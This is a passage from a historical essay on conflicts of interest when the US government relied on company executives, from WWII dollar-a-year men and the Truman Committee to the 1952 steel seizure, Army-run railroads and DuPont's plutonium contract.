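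The commission soon did more than advise. *Laying Administrative Foundations* describes how it began approving military contracts and reviewing applications for tax relief that let companies deduct the cost of new defense factories from their taxable income more quickly. An adviser with ties to a company can make a biased recommendation, but someone else can still reject it. That protection was weaker once the commission could approve contracts itself.

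As early as August 1940, the commission considered charges by newspaper columnists Drew Pearson and Robert Allen that Blackwell Smith, who worked for it, had also been representing oil companies.

At the Office of Production Management, the President approved the directors of the main divisions, and the office's four leaders, meeting as its council, then confirmed them. By November 1941 Roosevelt had delegated the power to appoint dollar-a-year men to Knudsen and Hillman. This let the agency that wanted to hire the men decide whether to appoint them, although industry and labor each had a representative in the process.

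Biggers had disclosed his position in a letter to his superiors. According to the Civilian Production Administration, the council's decision in his case let the staff keep their company ties and pay but did not list any decisions they had to leave to others. The office approved Administrative Order 30, a formal statement of its standards for dollar-a-year appointments, on October 30, 1941, nine months after the Biggers letter.

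### Keeping executives away from contracts

The most important safeguard was that the Army and Navy kept the power to sign contracts. When Nelson took over the War Production Board, he had the authority to do the buying himself, and many people urged him to set up an independent purchasing organization. He told the Truman Committee that he had refused to consider it. *Defensive War* quotes him explaining that the men he wanted could not have held contracting power "without having subjected themselves to great criticism." He also believed that a change would slow production.

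Barring these executives from signing any contracts went further than recusal. It kept them from signing contracts with their own companies, and nobody had to track when they should recuse themselves. It also let the government keep using executives whose company ties would have made them unacceptable as buyers.

The separation was incomplete, however. From January 1941 the War and Navy Departments had to submit major contracts to the Office of Production Management before awarding them. In November the office gave its director of purchases the right to review any proposal that required a new factory or large numbers of new machine tools, whatever its cost. A dollar-a-year man in the purchasing division might be able to delay a competitor's contract, even though he could not award one to his own company.

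It is hard to tell how much this power mattered in practice. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, complained in December 1941 that contracts took about 30 days to get through reviews in Washington, but he thought the final review by the Office of Production Management was already mostly a formality. Later that month the office and the War Department agreed that only proposals of $1 million or more would need its approval. By Knudsen's count, about 1,300 of the 24,713 supply contracts awarded so far were that large. At that rate, the office would review roughly one contract in 19, though these were worth the most to the companies.

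### Priorities and industry-wide decisions

The defense agencies kept control of priorities, and here the safeguard was to involve several people in each decision. Under the procedure the Office of Production Management adopted in February 1941, the Army and Navy Munitions Board rated military orders. For other orders, a group executive responsible for an area such as chemicals or metals proposed a rating. He took advice from committees that included Army and Navy representatives and members from industry. He then had to check the proposal with the purchasing and production divisions and consider the available statistics. An assistant compared the proposal with other groups' decisions and passed it to the director of priorities.

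An executive who wanted to favor his own company would have had to get the decision past all of these people. The procedure offered less protection against a bias they shared. If most of them came from large companies, they might all believe large companies were the most reliable suppliers, and each would see nothing wrong with the others' decisions.

The office also weakened one source of outside advice. Edward Stettinius, the director of priorities, had asked for full-time consultants on labor and prices. The council approved his procedures but dropped the requirement that the consultants work full time.

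Some of the most valuable decisions concerned whole industries. On January 21, 1941, the council agreed not to recommend a general cut in automobile production for the first half of the year. Knudsen, who had come to Washington from General Motors, was one of three members present. Hillman, whose position was supposed to balance Knudsen's, was absent. The members put off several labor questions until he could attend but decided the automobile question without him.

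That does not prove that Knudsen was protecting his old company. The Secretaries of War and the Navy agreed with him, and the same decision gave defense priority over civilian uses of steel. Hillman might have agreed too, since a cut would have put automobile workers out of jobs. But a rule barring Knudsen from General Motors' business would not have kept him out of this decision unless it covered the whole automobile industry. Even that rule would have missed someone like Biggers, whose company sold glass to automobile makers.

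The council also discussed setting up a department to collect information on idle factories and tools. The Secretary of War offered to look into transferring the Trecker brothers of Milwaukee to it. Their family ran a machine-tool company, so the brothers were well qualified to judge which tools the government could use. A toolmaker would also have learned from this information which companies had spare machines and which might soon need to buy more.

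### Who checked

In November 1941 the council of the Office of Production Management discussed sending an open letter to Senator Harry Truman, who had repeatedly criticized dollar-a-year men. The council would have offered in the letter to dismiss anyone shown to have misused his authority or favored his own firm. The members decided against any public action and agreed to supply, in the usual way, the information Truman's committee had requested.

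Even under the rejected promise, someone else would have had to prove favoritism, which is difficult when a decision has several plausible reasons. A rule that specifies in advance which cases an official must avoid is easier to enforce, because an investigator only has to show that the official took part.

A company could appeal for an exemption if one of the War Production Board's orders caused it unreasonable hardship, according to the Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). An appeal could help a firm that knew an order had hurt it, but was less useful to one that never learned why a competitor's request had received a higher rating.

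The Board also kept industry's advice more separate from government decisions than the committees of 1917 had. A government official chaired each industry advisory committee, and the committees could not set policy. Small, medium-sized and large companies all had seats, and the Board circulated summaries of most meetings to the rest of the industry. Labor had much less access of this kind. At the end of 1944 there were 773 active industry committees and 26 labor committees, with about as many more labor committees being formed.

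### How many there were

At the start of 1944 the War Production Board had 796 dollar-a-year and without-compensation executives on loan from their companies, and by the end of the year it had 533. Its total staff fell from 17,904 to 12,963 over the same period, so these executives made up a little over 4 percent of the staff at both dates.

That figure understates their influence. Most of the Board's staff were not executives, so the men on loan must have held a much larger share of its senior posts. Company executives continued to move into the top jobs. In September 1944 Hiland Batcheller, the president of Allegheny Ludlum Steel, became chief of operations, and in December Harold Boeschenstein, the president of Owens-Corning Fiberglas, became vice chairman for operations. The vice chairmen who came from the labor movement, Joseph Keenan and Clinton Golden, were responsible for labor and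 manpower.

The Board became somewhat less dependent on borrowed executives as the war went on. Their number fell by a third in 1944, while the whole staff shrank by 28 percent. The Board still recruited specialists from industry, but it filled more executive vacancies by promoting its own people, and salaried officials held a larger share of the executive posts. The argument that only company men could do the work was therefore strongest in 1940 and 1941, when the agencies were new. A government that borrows executives in an emergency could set a date for replacing them and start training their successors at once.

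## The Truman Committee's criticism and Donald Nelson's reply

Senator Harry Truman, a former small-business owner who led the Senate committee investigating the defense program, had worried about the influence of large companies from the start. When he proposed the investigation in February 1941, he warned against awarding contracts in a way that would enrich big businessmen and ruin small ones, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*. In January 1942, weeks after the country entered the war, his committee made a general argument against dollar-a-year men in *National defense. Investigation of national defense program, additional report* (1942), which Truman submitted to the Senate.

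### Bias without corruption

The committee's main argument was that dollar-a-year men "subconsciously reflect" opinions they had formed as managers of large businesses. The passage, which Glotzer (1942) quotes in *The Truman and Vinson Reports*, lists four subjects: competition from the government, taxes, the financing of new factories, and the profit to allow on war contracts. The argument did not depend on bribery or on officials steering contracts to their own employers.

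Shipbuilding shows how such opinions could matter. According to *What the Truman Report Revealed And What Should Be Done About It* (Howe, 1942), the committee found that battleships from private yards cost $8 million to $10 million more than those from government yards. Private yards were still going to build most of the ships. An official who had spent his career in private business might have seen government yards as a last resort and never asked whether they could build more. But his opinion would have made no difference if the government yards were already full.

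The committee also attributed several more specific beliefs to the dollar-a-year men. Each belief would have benefited large companies, but an official could also have defended it in good faith.

| Belief | Benefit to a large company | Reason an official might give |
|---|---|---|
| Only large companies can handle defense contracts | It wins the main contracts | Large companies already have the engineers and equipment |
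| A large company need not subcontract work it can do profitably | It keeps the profit on that work | One company is easier to supervise than dozens |
| Producers of strategic materials need not expand | It avoids a glut after the war | New plants use up steel and labor |
| A large company need not convert its existing plants | It keeps its civilian sales and gets extra plants at government expense | A new plant can be designed around the weapon |

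An official could find any of these reasons persuasive without thinking about his company's profits, especially if he had heard them from colleagues for years.

The committee argued that these beliefs shaped the whole program because the men had to approve all important contracts. It added that since the men represented the largest companies, the program in effect needed those companies' approval. This last claim goes too far, because an official can share his company's general outlook and still reject something the company wants.

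In the passage Howe quotes, the committee's point about future jobs concerned a whole "class of clients." An official from one steel company could stay out of that company's business and still care how the government treated steelmakers in general, and he might care even more if he hoped to work for a competitor later.

According to Glotzer, newspapers complained that the committee had generalized too much and should have named names. Names would have been essential if the committee had been accusing particular men of favoritism, but it was describing an outlook that many of them shared. Such a charge is difficult to prove because subconscious bias leaves no direct evidence. The only way to test it is to ask whether something else explains the officials' decisions equally well.

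### Aluminum and other metals

The United States needed far more aluminum for airplanes, and critics blamed the main producer for the shortage. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, told the committee that if the country lost the war, it might be "because of the recalcitrance of the Aluminum Company of America." Time magazine called the charge startling even for Ickes.

The committee thought producers of strategic materials feared having too much capacity after the war, which could make them reluctant to expand even when the government offered to pay. Suppose a company sells 100,000 tons of metal a year at a profit of $50 a ton, or $5 million. The government then builds it a plant to produce another 50,000 tons. During the war the company earns $7.5 million a year. When peace comes, the extra metal drives the profit down to $20 a ton, so the company earns only $3 million a year even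 if it sells everything it can make. The plant would add $7.5 million to the company's profits over a three-year war, but four years of peace would more than cancel that gain.

The government had much more to lose from running out of aluminum during a war than from having too much of it later. An official from a metals company might not have seen it that way, because companies that had survived the 1930s had good reason to fear idle plants. An executive who had learned to be careful about expansion could easily have advised the government to be careful too.

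The March 1941 order that put defense customers first threatened aluminum producers less than new plants would have. It only divided the existing supply, so it created no new competitors or surplus plants. But officials with no ties to industry would probably have issued it too, since a new plant takes many months to build and airplane makers needed metal immediately.

Ickes also accused the company, not the officials who dealt with it, and officials can push hard for expansion even when a company resists. To show that dollar-a-year men were biased, the committee had to show that they accepted the company's arguments too readily. Stettinius, who was in charge of raw materials, came from a steel company that had no obvious reason to protect aluminum producers from a surplus. If he was too cautious about aluminum, a steelmaker's general fear of overcapacity would explain it better than his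 company's profits.

Glotzer reports that the committee also accused copper, lead and zinc producers of withholding increases in output to get higher prices. The government later signed contracts that raised the price of copper by 42 percent and of zinc by 33 percent. The companies' profits had already risen by 30 percent in the first nine months of 1941, compared with the same period of 1940.

The producers clearly gained, but higher prices can be a sensible way to get more metal. A mine with poor ore may be profitable only at the higher price. Glotzer's wording suggests that at least some of the increase applied only to output above the 1941 level. If so, the government was paying extra for additional metal, which is much easier to defend than paying more for metal it would have received anyway.

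### The car plants

The committee had a stronger case on the conversion of car plants to war work. Knudsen and other identifiable officials had helped the car industry by deciding in January 1941 not to recommend a general cut in production.

According to Howe's summary, the committee believed that carmakers refused to convert because they were making so much money from civilian cars. Ford, Chrysler and General Motors together earned $430.6 million in the first nine months of 1941. Glotzer compares this with $408.2 million in 1940 and $296.1 million in 1939.

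These figures show that the companies were doing well, but not how much of their profit came from cars. The committee cited them to rebut manufacturers who said that heavy taxes left no real profit in large defense contracts. The totals can't settle that question either, because they combine civilian and defense work.

Another congressional investigation, by the House Naval Affairs Committee under Carl Vinson, had profit figures for defense work alone. According to Glotzer, it found that the Cleveland Diesel division of General Motors had earned 12 to 27 percent on fifteen naval contracts worth between $1 million and $18 million each. At those rates, a company had no reason to refuse defense work, but it would earn more if it could also keep its car plants running. The Truman Committee accused the large companies of wanting to do both, with the government paying directly or indirectly for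 the additional plants.

Carmakers also opposed a plan to use their plants for war production, which Walter Reuther, a leader of the auto workers' union, had proposed long before they stopped making cars. The socialist writer Roland (1942), in *Guthrie Resignation Shows Bosses Can't Plan Production*, argued that employers rejected it mainly because they did not want unions planning production at all. If he was right, they were protecting their control over the factories more than their car profits. The plan may also have had practical faults, which Roland did not discuss.

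There were other reasons to put off conversion in 1941. The country was not yet at war, and *Defensive War* suggests that Roosevelt's government avoided moving so fast that it would permanently alienate its opponents. When war came in December, only about 15 percent of industrial production was military. *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the war economy, puts unemployment at 5 million at the end of 1941. With so many people out of work, an official could reasonably have preferred to build new factories and leave car workers in their jobs. This argument was weaker for scarce materials, because every car used steel that a tank or ship might need.

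The policy changed quickly after Pearl Harbor. Roosevelt called for 60,000 airplanes, 45,000 tanks and 20,000 antiaircraft guns in 1942. Donald Nelson, the chairman of the new War Production Board, published a study concluding that the country could meet these goals only by converting many peacetime plants, and he set aside the next six months to do it, according to Victory (1942), a government bulletin. Typewriter makers, among the latest to begin converting, were going to make guns. On February 13 Nelson and Philip D. Reed, who headed the Board's Bureau of Industry Branches, explained the program to business editors at a conference, which the Board published as *Converting Industry* (1942).

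Nelson had kept most of the staff of the Office of Production Management, so many of the people who carried out conversion had worked there when the office was delaying it. This suggests that the war mattered more than the officials' backgrounds. They may still have been biased, though, because their companies' interests had changed too. A carmaker that could no longer get steel for cars needed war orders to keep its plants open.

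### What federal pay could change

The committee proposed that the executives receive federal pay and end their financial ties with the companies. Glotzer agreed with Howe that this would not cure a subconscious bias, and added that the men were not just representatives of their companies but "the companies themselves."

The socialist critics were right about beliefs, but if the government had paid an official's salary, a company could not have stopped it because it disliked his decisions. The company could have influenced him only through the hope of a future job, which is less certain than a salary and which another company might offer instead.

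Federal pay would also have changed who took the jobs. Executives who accepted a large pay cut might have been more committed to public service, or just older and richer. Some would have gone on to careers in government, and their views might have changed as their career prospects did. But in early 1942 the country could not wait years for that change.

A more direct remedy for a shared outlook is to give people with other outlooks some power over the decision. Nelson's reorganization mostly reduced their power. The Office of Production Management had included Floyd Odlum's campaign to spread contracts among small manufacturers. According to *Defensive War*, Odlum left, other divisions absorbed his organization, and the campaign stopped. Labor also lost influence when Sidney Hillman stopped being one of the defense agency's two heads. He remained chief of the Labor Division in name but in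 practice dropped out.

When unions asked for seats on planning boards, Nelson instead set up committees of managers and workers in munitions plants to encourage production. Roland quotes *Business Week*, which reported that one purpose was to "divert the unions from their demand for a bigger voice in management." The committees could collect useful ideas from the shop floor, but they had no say over how Washington divided contracts between large and small companies.

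Nelson did create one body that could challenge the industry branches, a Planning Committee under the economist Robert Nathan. It had no administrative duties and studied the production program as a whole. Its members could point out that an industry was converting too slowly without then having to work with that industry every day. But they could only make suggestions to Nelson, who decided what to do.

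The Truman Committee itself continued to rely on industry's expertise. In the spring of 1942 it recommended that the Board set up a section to plan aircraft production, under a trained executive "drafted from the industry." *Discussion of Truman Committee Report*, a written reply, stated that the Board's Aircraft Branch already did this kind of planning. The recommendation was consistent with the committee's position on pay, since the government could have paid the executive it drafted. But he would have brought the aircraft industry's opinions with him, and the committee had warned in January that such opinions were the problem.

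### Nelson's testimony

Nelson appeared before the committee on January 28, 1942. He complained that the committee was hampering him by frightening businessmen whom the war effort badly needed, according to the caption of the Truman Library's press photograph *Donald M. Nelson and Senator Harry S. Truman* (1942). He said he had to have dollar-a-year men because their knowledge of business was essential. *Time* magazine welcomed the open fight, since disputes in the old defense agencies had tended to die away without settling anything.

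The need for business knowledge was a good reason to hire executives, but not to leave them on company payrolls. Nelson defended that practice by pointing to the difference in pay. According to Glotzer, who was mocking him, Nelson held that such men could not be expected to give up their private incomes for government salaries of about $10,000 a year.

Nelson did not show that executives would have refused to serve on those terms. Some probably would have, particularly those with large mortgages or families to support. Others might have accepted in the weeks after Pearl Harbor, when patriotic feeling was strongest. The government could have found out by offering salaried posts first and using company pay only when a qualified person turned one down. Congress could also have raised the salaries for a few hundred senior jobs. This would have cost little compared with war production, which had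 already reached $2.2 billion a month.

Nelson's complaint about frightened businessmen was harder to answer. The committee had criticized dollar-a-year men as a group, so an executive who joined the Board could expect suspicion however well he behaved. Honest officials would have had less to fear if the committee had investigated particular decisions instead.

Nelson's main safeguard was to leave the signing of contracts to the Army and Navy. He told the committee he had been "overzealous" about this. The Board still had a Contract Review Branch, which the committee examined in its hearings (Senate Special Committee Investigating the National Defense Program, *National defense. Investigation of national defense program, hearings*, 1942).

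Even a complete separation would have addressed only part of the committee's criticism. The committee was more concerned about officials' views on expansion and conversion, and the Board kept its power over both. Moving contracts to the military would not necessarily have helped small firms either, because, in Glotzer's account, the committee also found "big business minds" in the War and Navy Departments.

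Truman did not stop Nelson from keeping the men and had little power to do so. The committee could compel witnesses to appear but could not enforce its recommendations or punish anyone, as the journalist High (1943) explained in an admiring article. Its influence came from publicity and officials' fear of an investigation. The War Production Board and other agencies each assigned a full-time representative to the committee to act quickly on its findings.

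The timing also favored Nelson. The committee's findings of waste and corruption had helped persuade the government to centralize war production, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office. Roosevelt had given Nelson all the powers of the Board, whose other members only advised him. If Truman had fought Nelson over staff in Nelson's first weeks, Truman would have weakened an arrangement that his committee had helped bring about. Letting Nelson choose his staff also made it easier to hold him responsible for the results.

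Truman also had political reasons for caution. After the declaration of war in December, critics in the White House and Congress had called for dissolving the committee. It survived by arguing that its work was now more important than ever, and it would have been vulnerable if Nelson could blame it for production delays. Truman thought of the committee as a "benevolent policeman," and he kept watching the dollar-a-year men after Nelson refused to give them up.

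### Robert Guthrie's resignation

The dispute resumed in March 1942, when Robert R. Guthrie resigned as chief of the Board's textile, clothing and equipage division. He left during Nelson's first 60 days in charge, according to Time, and a couple of his assistants went with him.

Accounts of Guthrie's complaint differ. Roland wrote in March that Guthrie was protesting against the owners of textile mills and leather goods factories, who would not cooperate honestly with him, not against his superiors. But Time's *The Pain and the Necessity*, published after the Truman Committee investigated, reported that Guthrie blamed the Board's dollar-a-year men in general for slowing the war effort.

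Both complaints could have been justified. A factory owner who expected to lose his civilian business had good reason to delay conversion, and an official from the same industry might have been slow to force him. Roland predicted that companies with large war orders would cooperate readily and companies facing material shortages would resist. By the same reasoning, a dollar-a-year man from a consumer goods industry would have had more reason to delay conversion than one from an aircraft company.

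Roland also underestimated the government's power over owners who would not cooperate. He thought it was helpless because it owned neither their materials nor their plants. But Roosevelt had given the Board his authority over priorities, raw materials and factories, so Nelson's officials could cut off a manufacturer's supplies. If they did not use this power, Guthrie had a reason to blame them as well as the owners.

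Two congressional committees investigated the affair. A special committee of the House Military Affairs Committee issued an interim report, which May (1942) submitted as *National defense. Investigation of national defense program, interim report*. The Truman Committee's report appeared in June as part 8 of its series (Truman (1942), *National defense. Investigation of national defense program, additional [reports]*). It examined how dollar-a-year men had run the conversion program, especially in industries under the Board's Consumers' Durable Goods Branch, so the inquiry went well beyond Guthrie's textile division.

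According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, the committee concluded that dollar-a-year men could not escape a "subconscious gravitation to their own industries." It also thought this attachment might have slowed war production. The committee had said something similar in January, but it now had accusations from a man who had worked inside the Board and could describe how it handled particular industries.

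Guthrie's career counts against the broadest form of the charge, that a background in business made it impossible to put war production first. He was a businessman himself, described by Roland in hostile terms as a former sewing machine monopolist, yet he did not share his colleagues' caution. His resignation suggests that executives varied a good deal, and that it mattered which ones the Board put in charge of conversion.

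The committee saw the problem as more than one of personnel. It followed the Guthrie report with a four-page report on conversion and the changes it thought the Board needed to make. Unclear responsibility could also slow conversion, since an official who is unsure of his authority to shut down an industry may wait for someone else to act.

### Later judgments

Historians have been more sympathetic to Nelson on small firms. The Senate Historical Office quotes Alonzo Hamby, a biographer of Truman, who thought that efficient war production through tens of thousands of small enterprises "was never feasible." In Hamby's view, the war was bound to make large manufacturers larger. If so, the dollar-a-year men were often right to prefer large companies, whatever their motives. That would not excuse every decision, because a small firm that could not build a bomber might still have made parts for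 one.

The Senate Historical Office credits the committee with saving taxpayers billions of dollars by uncovering waste and fraud. In 1943, High estimated the savings at a billion dollars or more, a quarter of it from the construction of Army camps. The committee also exposed faulty engine inspections and persuaded the Navy to adopt a better landing craft. These successes are good evidence that the committee could find waste, but weaker evidence for its theory of subconscious bias, which was much harder to check than the cost of a camp.

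*Industrial Mobilization* explains the delay differently. It calls the American effort inefficient and notes that the government took from August 1939 to May 1943 to build up its mobilization agencies. *Defensive War* likewise describes Knudsen as handicapped by a weak and divided organization, and credits him with contributing greatly to factory expansion.

Truman partly accepted this explanation at the time. In August 1941, when Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked him who was to blame for the poor organization of defense, Truman conceded that the White House was responsible. But in January, according to Howe, his committee excused Roosevelt on the ground that the Office of Production Management had never asked him for more power.

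Weak organization explains some of the delay better than bias does. Without clear authority, even an impartial official would have struggled to make an industry convert. But weak organization does not explain the January 1941 decision on cars, because the office's leaders already had the authority to recommend a cut and chose not to.

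## Leaving company executives in charge under federal orders or contracts

The Truman Committee objected to executives who moved to Washington and made decisions for whole industries. A government can avoid this by leaving executives at their companies and giving the orders itself. The federal government seized companies more than four dozen times in labor disputes during the Second World War, according to Lawfare, and could hardly have recruited new managers each time.

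In 1952, when Youngstown Sheet and Tube was fighting its seizure, Walter Watson, a company vice president, swore that steelmaking "requires the constant attendance of persons who are thoroughly experienced." He was warning against government agents, but this is also a good argument for keeping the company's own managers.

Many seizures were also too short to justify replacing the companies' executives. In 1918, McAdoo took nearly five months to announce that federal managers must leave their companies, whereas the Army returned the railroads 22 days after seizing them in December 1943. An executive who stays with his company also doesn't have to rebuild his career when the seizure ends.

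This arrangement can also make responsibility clearer. A dollar-a-year man spoke for the government while his company paid him, but a company president under federal orders openly works for the company, and the official who gives the orders is responsible for them. This advantage disappears if the official leaves the important decisions to the company president.

### The steel seizure of 1952

Truman seized most of the steel industry on April 8, 1952, during the Korean War, hours before the United Steelworkers planned to strike. That night Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, telegraphed the president of each company, appointing him "Operating Manager for the United States" and asking him to acknowledge the appointment by wire. The telegram is printed in the Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952).

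An operating manager had to keep the mills running, follow Sawyer's orders, fly the American flag over the plants and keep separate books for the period of government operation, but was otherwise to continue as before. In his first order, Sawyer stated that the companies' officers and employees were now "serving the Government of the United States," but he also let the companies go on paying dividends and kept their existing obligations in force. He did not offer the managers a federal salary in either the telegram or the order.

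The steel executives who managed the seized mills for the government remained company presidents, so they still had to protect their shareholders. Holtzoff (1952), in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, recorded that Youngstown, Republic and Bethlehem were in court the day after the seizure. J. Lester Mauthe ran Youngstown for the United States while Youngstown sued to take its mills back. Clarence Randall of Inland Steel, another operating manager, went on national radio and television to attack the seizure.

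Neither man was necessarily disloyal to the government. A company president could obey Sawyer's orders and still ask a court to cancel them, and Sawyer knew he was appointing company presidents. Their duties to the government and to their companies were also mostly compatible on production, because the government needed steel and the companies made money by selling it.

The duties conflicted over wages, which were the reason for the seizure. Truman's order gave Sawyer the power to set pay and working conditions. Youngstown's director of industrial relations expected Sawyer to order a raise at the company's expense, which he believed would cost millions of dollars a year. If Sawyer had done so, Mauthe would have had to pay the raise that his company was asking a court to prevent.

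The separate books created a less obvious conflict. Government lawyers told the court that the companies could recover any damages caused by the seizure. The operating managers were therefore keeping the accounts that their companies might later use to claim money from the government. A manager could have helped his company without falsifying anything, by recording doubtful losses generously and leaving the government to challenge them.

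The companies complained that federal agents might disrupt their plants and reveal trade secrets to competitors. The government replied that the seizure would do no irreparable harm because company management was still "in control." That was a sensible legal argument, but stressing how little had changed weakened the claim that the presidents were now working for the United States and gave people less reason to think that the managers' loyalties had changed.

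Judge David Pine ruled against the seizure on April 29, and the workers walked out. The Court of Appeals suspended his ruling the next day, which restored the government's control. On May 1 Truman telegraphed company presidents, including Charles White of Republic, Arthur Homer of Bethlehem and Randall. According to the Truman Library (1952), he wanted the heads of the six largest companies at the White House on May 3 to negotiate with the union. White, Homer and Randall were all on Sawyer's list of operating managers, so they bargained for the owners while running the mills for the government.

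Sawyer never imposed a raise. On May 3 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case and barred him from changing pay or conditions in the meantime unless the companies and the union both consented. It ruled in June that Truman had no authority to seize the mills. The operating managers therefore never had to choose between a government order to raise pay and their companies' interests.

The arrangement also depends on executives being willing to follow government orders. The ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952* reports that in 1944 the managers of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order company, ignored a War Labor Board order to recognize a union with 12,000 members on strike. Soldiers eventually carried the chief executive out of the building. The steel presidents fought the government in court but kept making steel, which was much easier for Sawyer to accept.

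### Railroad presidents in uniform

The Army went further with the railroads and made some of their presidents Army officers. Roosevelt ordered the first of these seizures on December 27, 1943, three days before a planned strike. In *Executive Order 9412*, Roosevelt (1943) instructed the Secretary of War to let managements keep their functions "to the maximum degree possible" and allowed the companies to continue paying dividends.

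TIME's *LABOR* (1944) described two officers arriving at the Union Pacific's headquarters in Omaha with a copy of the order. The railroad's president, Bill Jeffers, offered them anything they wanted. His staff found them desks and gave them an advertising folder with a map of the railroad. Frederick Williamson, the president of the New York Central, became a colonel in charge of the eastern region. Six other railroad heads also became colonels overnight and stayed in their jobs.

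When the seizure ended, the colonels gave back their commissions. The socialist writer Coolidge (1944), in *What Labor Can Learn from Recent RR Situation*, called the seizure phony because putting "a few corporation presidents in army uniforms" did not take the railroads away from their owners. Coolidge was right about ownership, but Roosevelt had seized the railroads to keep trains running, and service continued.

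Truman seized the railroads in 1946 through a civilian agency, the Office of Defense Transportation, according to the Truman Library. The Army was in charge again in 1948 and in August 1950, when Truman took over nearly 200 railroads two months into the Korean War. The best account of the 1950 arrangement is the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Dispute Between the Railway Carriers and Four Operating Brotherhoods* (1951). Karl Bendetsen, the Assistant Secretary of the Army responsible for the railroads, told the committee that he had never run one. He divided the country into seven regions and staffed them with reserve officers recalled to active duty. All seven regional directors were top railroad executives. The assistant to the chief of operations, a brigadier general, was also a vice president of the Pennsylvania Railroad.

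The regional directors included the presidents of the New York Central, the Baltimore and Ohio, and the Chicago, Rock Island & Pacific. John Farrington of the Rock Island kept control of his own railroad while supervising 20 others. A newspaper photograph of him in his colonel's uniform was captioned *Same Job, Different Clothes*. Alfred Smith of the New York Central had held similar power over the Pennsylvania in 1918, but McAdoo's severance rule eventually made him leave his own railroad, which Farrington did not have to do.

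The source of the colonels' pay is less certain. Reserve officers on active duty normally received Army pay, but these men were still running their railroads, and their companies had no obvious reason to stop their salaries. Neither TIME in 1944 nor the Senate committee in 1951 reported whether they received both.

Company profits created another conflict, because the railroads no longer had a fixed income, as they had in 1918. Bendetsen planned to let the owners keep any profits they made under federal control and bear any losses. If a regional director had moved freight worth $1 million in profit from a competitor's line to his own, his company would have gained what the competitor lost.

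There is no sign that any director did this. The committee found that the railroads had run smoothly, though it was investigating a labor dispute and had little reason to look for favoritism between companies. The directors may also have had few chances to show favoritism. Bendetsen called his regional staff "channels of communication," which suggests that they mainly passed orders to railroads whose own managers still ran the trains.

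### What the unions objected to

The railroad unions objected to who exercised federal control, not to federal control itself. Two of them had telegraphed Truman on August 4, 1950, to request a seizure. The Army appointed no railroad union members to its railroad organization and did not ask the unions for advice. Union witnesses told the committee that government decisions felt like management's decisions with the power of the government behind them.

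In February 1951, after railroad yard workers across the country had called in sick, the Army ordered employees back within 48 hours and threatened to dismiss those who stayed out. Time noted that no private employer could have done that. The same order raised yard workers' pay by 12 cents an hour and train crews' pay by 5 cents.

These raises were about half of what the companies had accepted in December, in a tentative settlement that the unions rejected. That settlement would have given yard workers 25 cents more an hour by January and train crews 10 cents more. For the 180,000 men in train crews, the 5-cent difference came to about $18 million a year if each worked 2,000 hours. Since the owners were going to keep the profits, most of that money would have stayed with the companies whose presidents were advising the Army.

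An impartial official might have chosen the same figures. A small raise kept men at work while leaving the unions a reason to settle, and the Army could hardly have granted all the unions' demands without removing the companies' reason to bargain. But an impartial official could have defended the decision more easily. The committee pointed out that employees could see the raise as management setting wages on its own during a dispute, which would have been an unfair labor practice in most other industries.

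The 1943 seizure had produced a different complaint. According to TIME, the unions were almost angrier about the method than the money, because Roosevelt had taken over their case a day before they were due to argue it before the National Mediation Board. Coolidge reported that they eventually received raises of 9 to 11 cents an hour, although Roosevelt's economic stabilizer, Fred Vinson, had earlier vetoed 8 cents and offered 4. Seven railroad presidents were in uniform, but this did not keep wages down when the White House was making the decision.

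The committee approved of commissioning the executives because the Army had too few people who could run a railroad. The committee also wanted experienced union men in equally responsible positions. It argued that seizure should be unpleasant and unpredictable for both sides, so that both would try to avoid it. Three Republican members, including Robert Taft and Richard Nixon, dissented and accused the majority of favoring the unions, but they did not defend the Army's choice of staff.

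Executives who are comfortable under federal control have less reason to end it. That may be one reason the 1950 seizure lasted so long, though the unions also turned down several offers. The two sides took another 21 months to settle, according to the U.S. Army's *When an Army at war must help at home* (2007). Leaving executives in charge for nearly two years is harder to justify than doing so for three weeks, because the government has time to find independent managers.

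### DuPont's one-dollar fee

A contract lets a government set terms before work begins, instead of improvising them after a seizure. In late 1942 Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the atomic bomb project, asked the chemical company DuPont to design, build and run the plants that would make plutonium. Neither DuPont nor anyone else had done anything like it before.

DuPont had reasons to be careful about profit. In the 1930s the Senate's munitions investigation had questioned its leaders about their earnings from the First World War, and critics called them merchants of death. DuPont agreed to the plutonium work on condition that the government repay its costs, protect it against losses and pay a fee of one dollar. The government received the patents from the work, and DuPont said it did not want to stay in the atomic business after the war.

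These terms removed the incentive that Bethlehem Steel had in 1918, when it could earn more by starting with a high estimate. The main plutonium works, at Hanford in Washington State, cost roughly $350 million to build, so a 2 percent fee would have been worth $7 million. With a fee of one dollar, DuPont earned nothing extra by making the project larger or slower. Groves recalled in his memoirs that government auditors later asked DuPont to return 33 cents because the contract had ended early.

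DuPont's managers stayed in the company and used its methods, sometimes against the advice of the government's scientists. The physicists had designed a reactor with 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel, but DuPont's engineers insisted on room for about 500 more in case the calculations were wrong. When the first large reactor started up in 1944, a by-product of the reaction unexpectedly shut it down, and the extra tubes supplied enough power to keep it running. The government might not have gained this caution by hiring a few DuPont executives as individuals, because it was the habit of a whole engineering department.

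Because the contract terms repaid all its costs, DuPont had little financial reason to save money, whatever its fee. But it did have a reputation to protect, and it wanted to finish the job and leave.

Other companies wanted more than a one-dollar fee. General Electric took over Hanford in 1946 as part of a deal in which the government also financed an atomic research laboratory near the company's base in Schenectady, New York. General Electric later became a major seller of nuclear power plants. Even a contractor that accepts a low fee can profit from what its employees learn on the job.

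The government still uses this model at the Energy Department, where contractors run 16 of the 17 national laboratories. The contractors include universities, nonprofit organizations, companies and partnerships. The contractor employs the staff, but most employees keep their jobs when a new contractor takes over. This protects continuity without committing the government to one company permanently. Most of the scientists also have no former employer to return to.

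### Rules on organizational conflicts of interest

DuPont had few ways to use its plutonium contract to win other business. Many contractors have such opportunities, and federal procurement rules put the problem in a separate category, organizational conflicts of interest. A company has this kind of conflict when its other activities could keep it from giving the government impartial advice or work, or could give it an unfair advantage over competitors.

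Bidders first tell the agency about business relationships that might create a conflict. The official in charge of the contract has to look for significant conflicts before awarding it. The agency can then reject the company, change the work or accept a plan for controlling the conflict.

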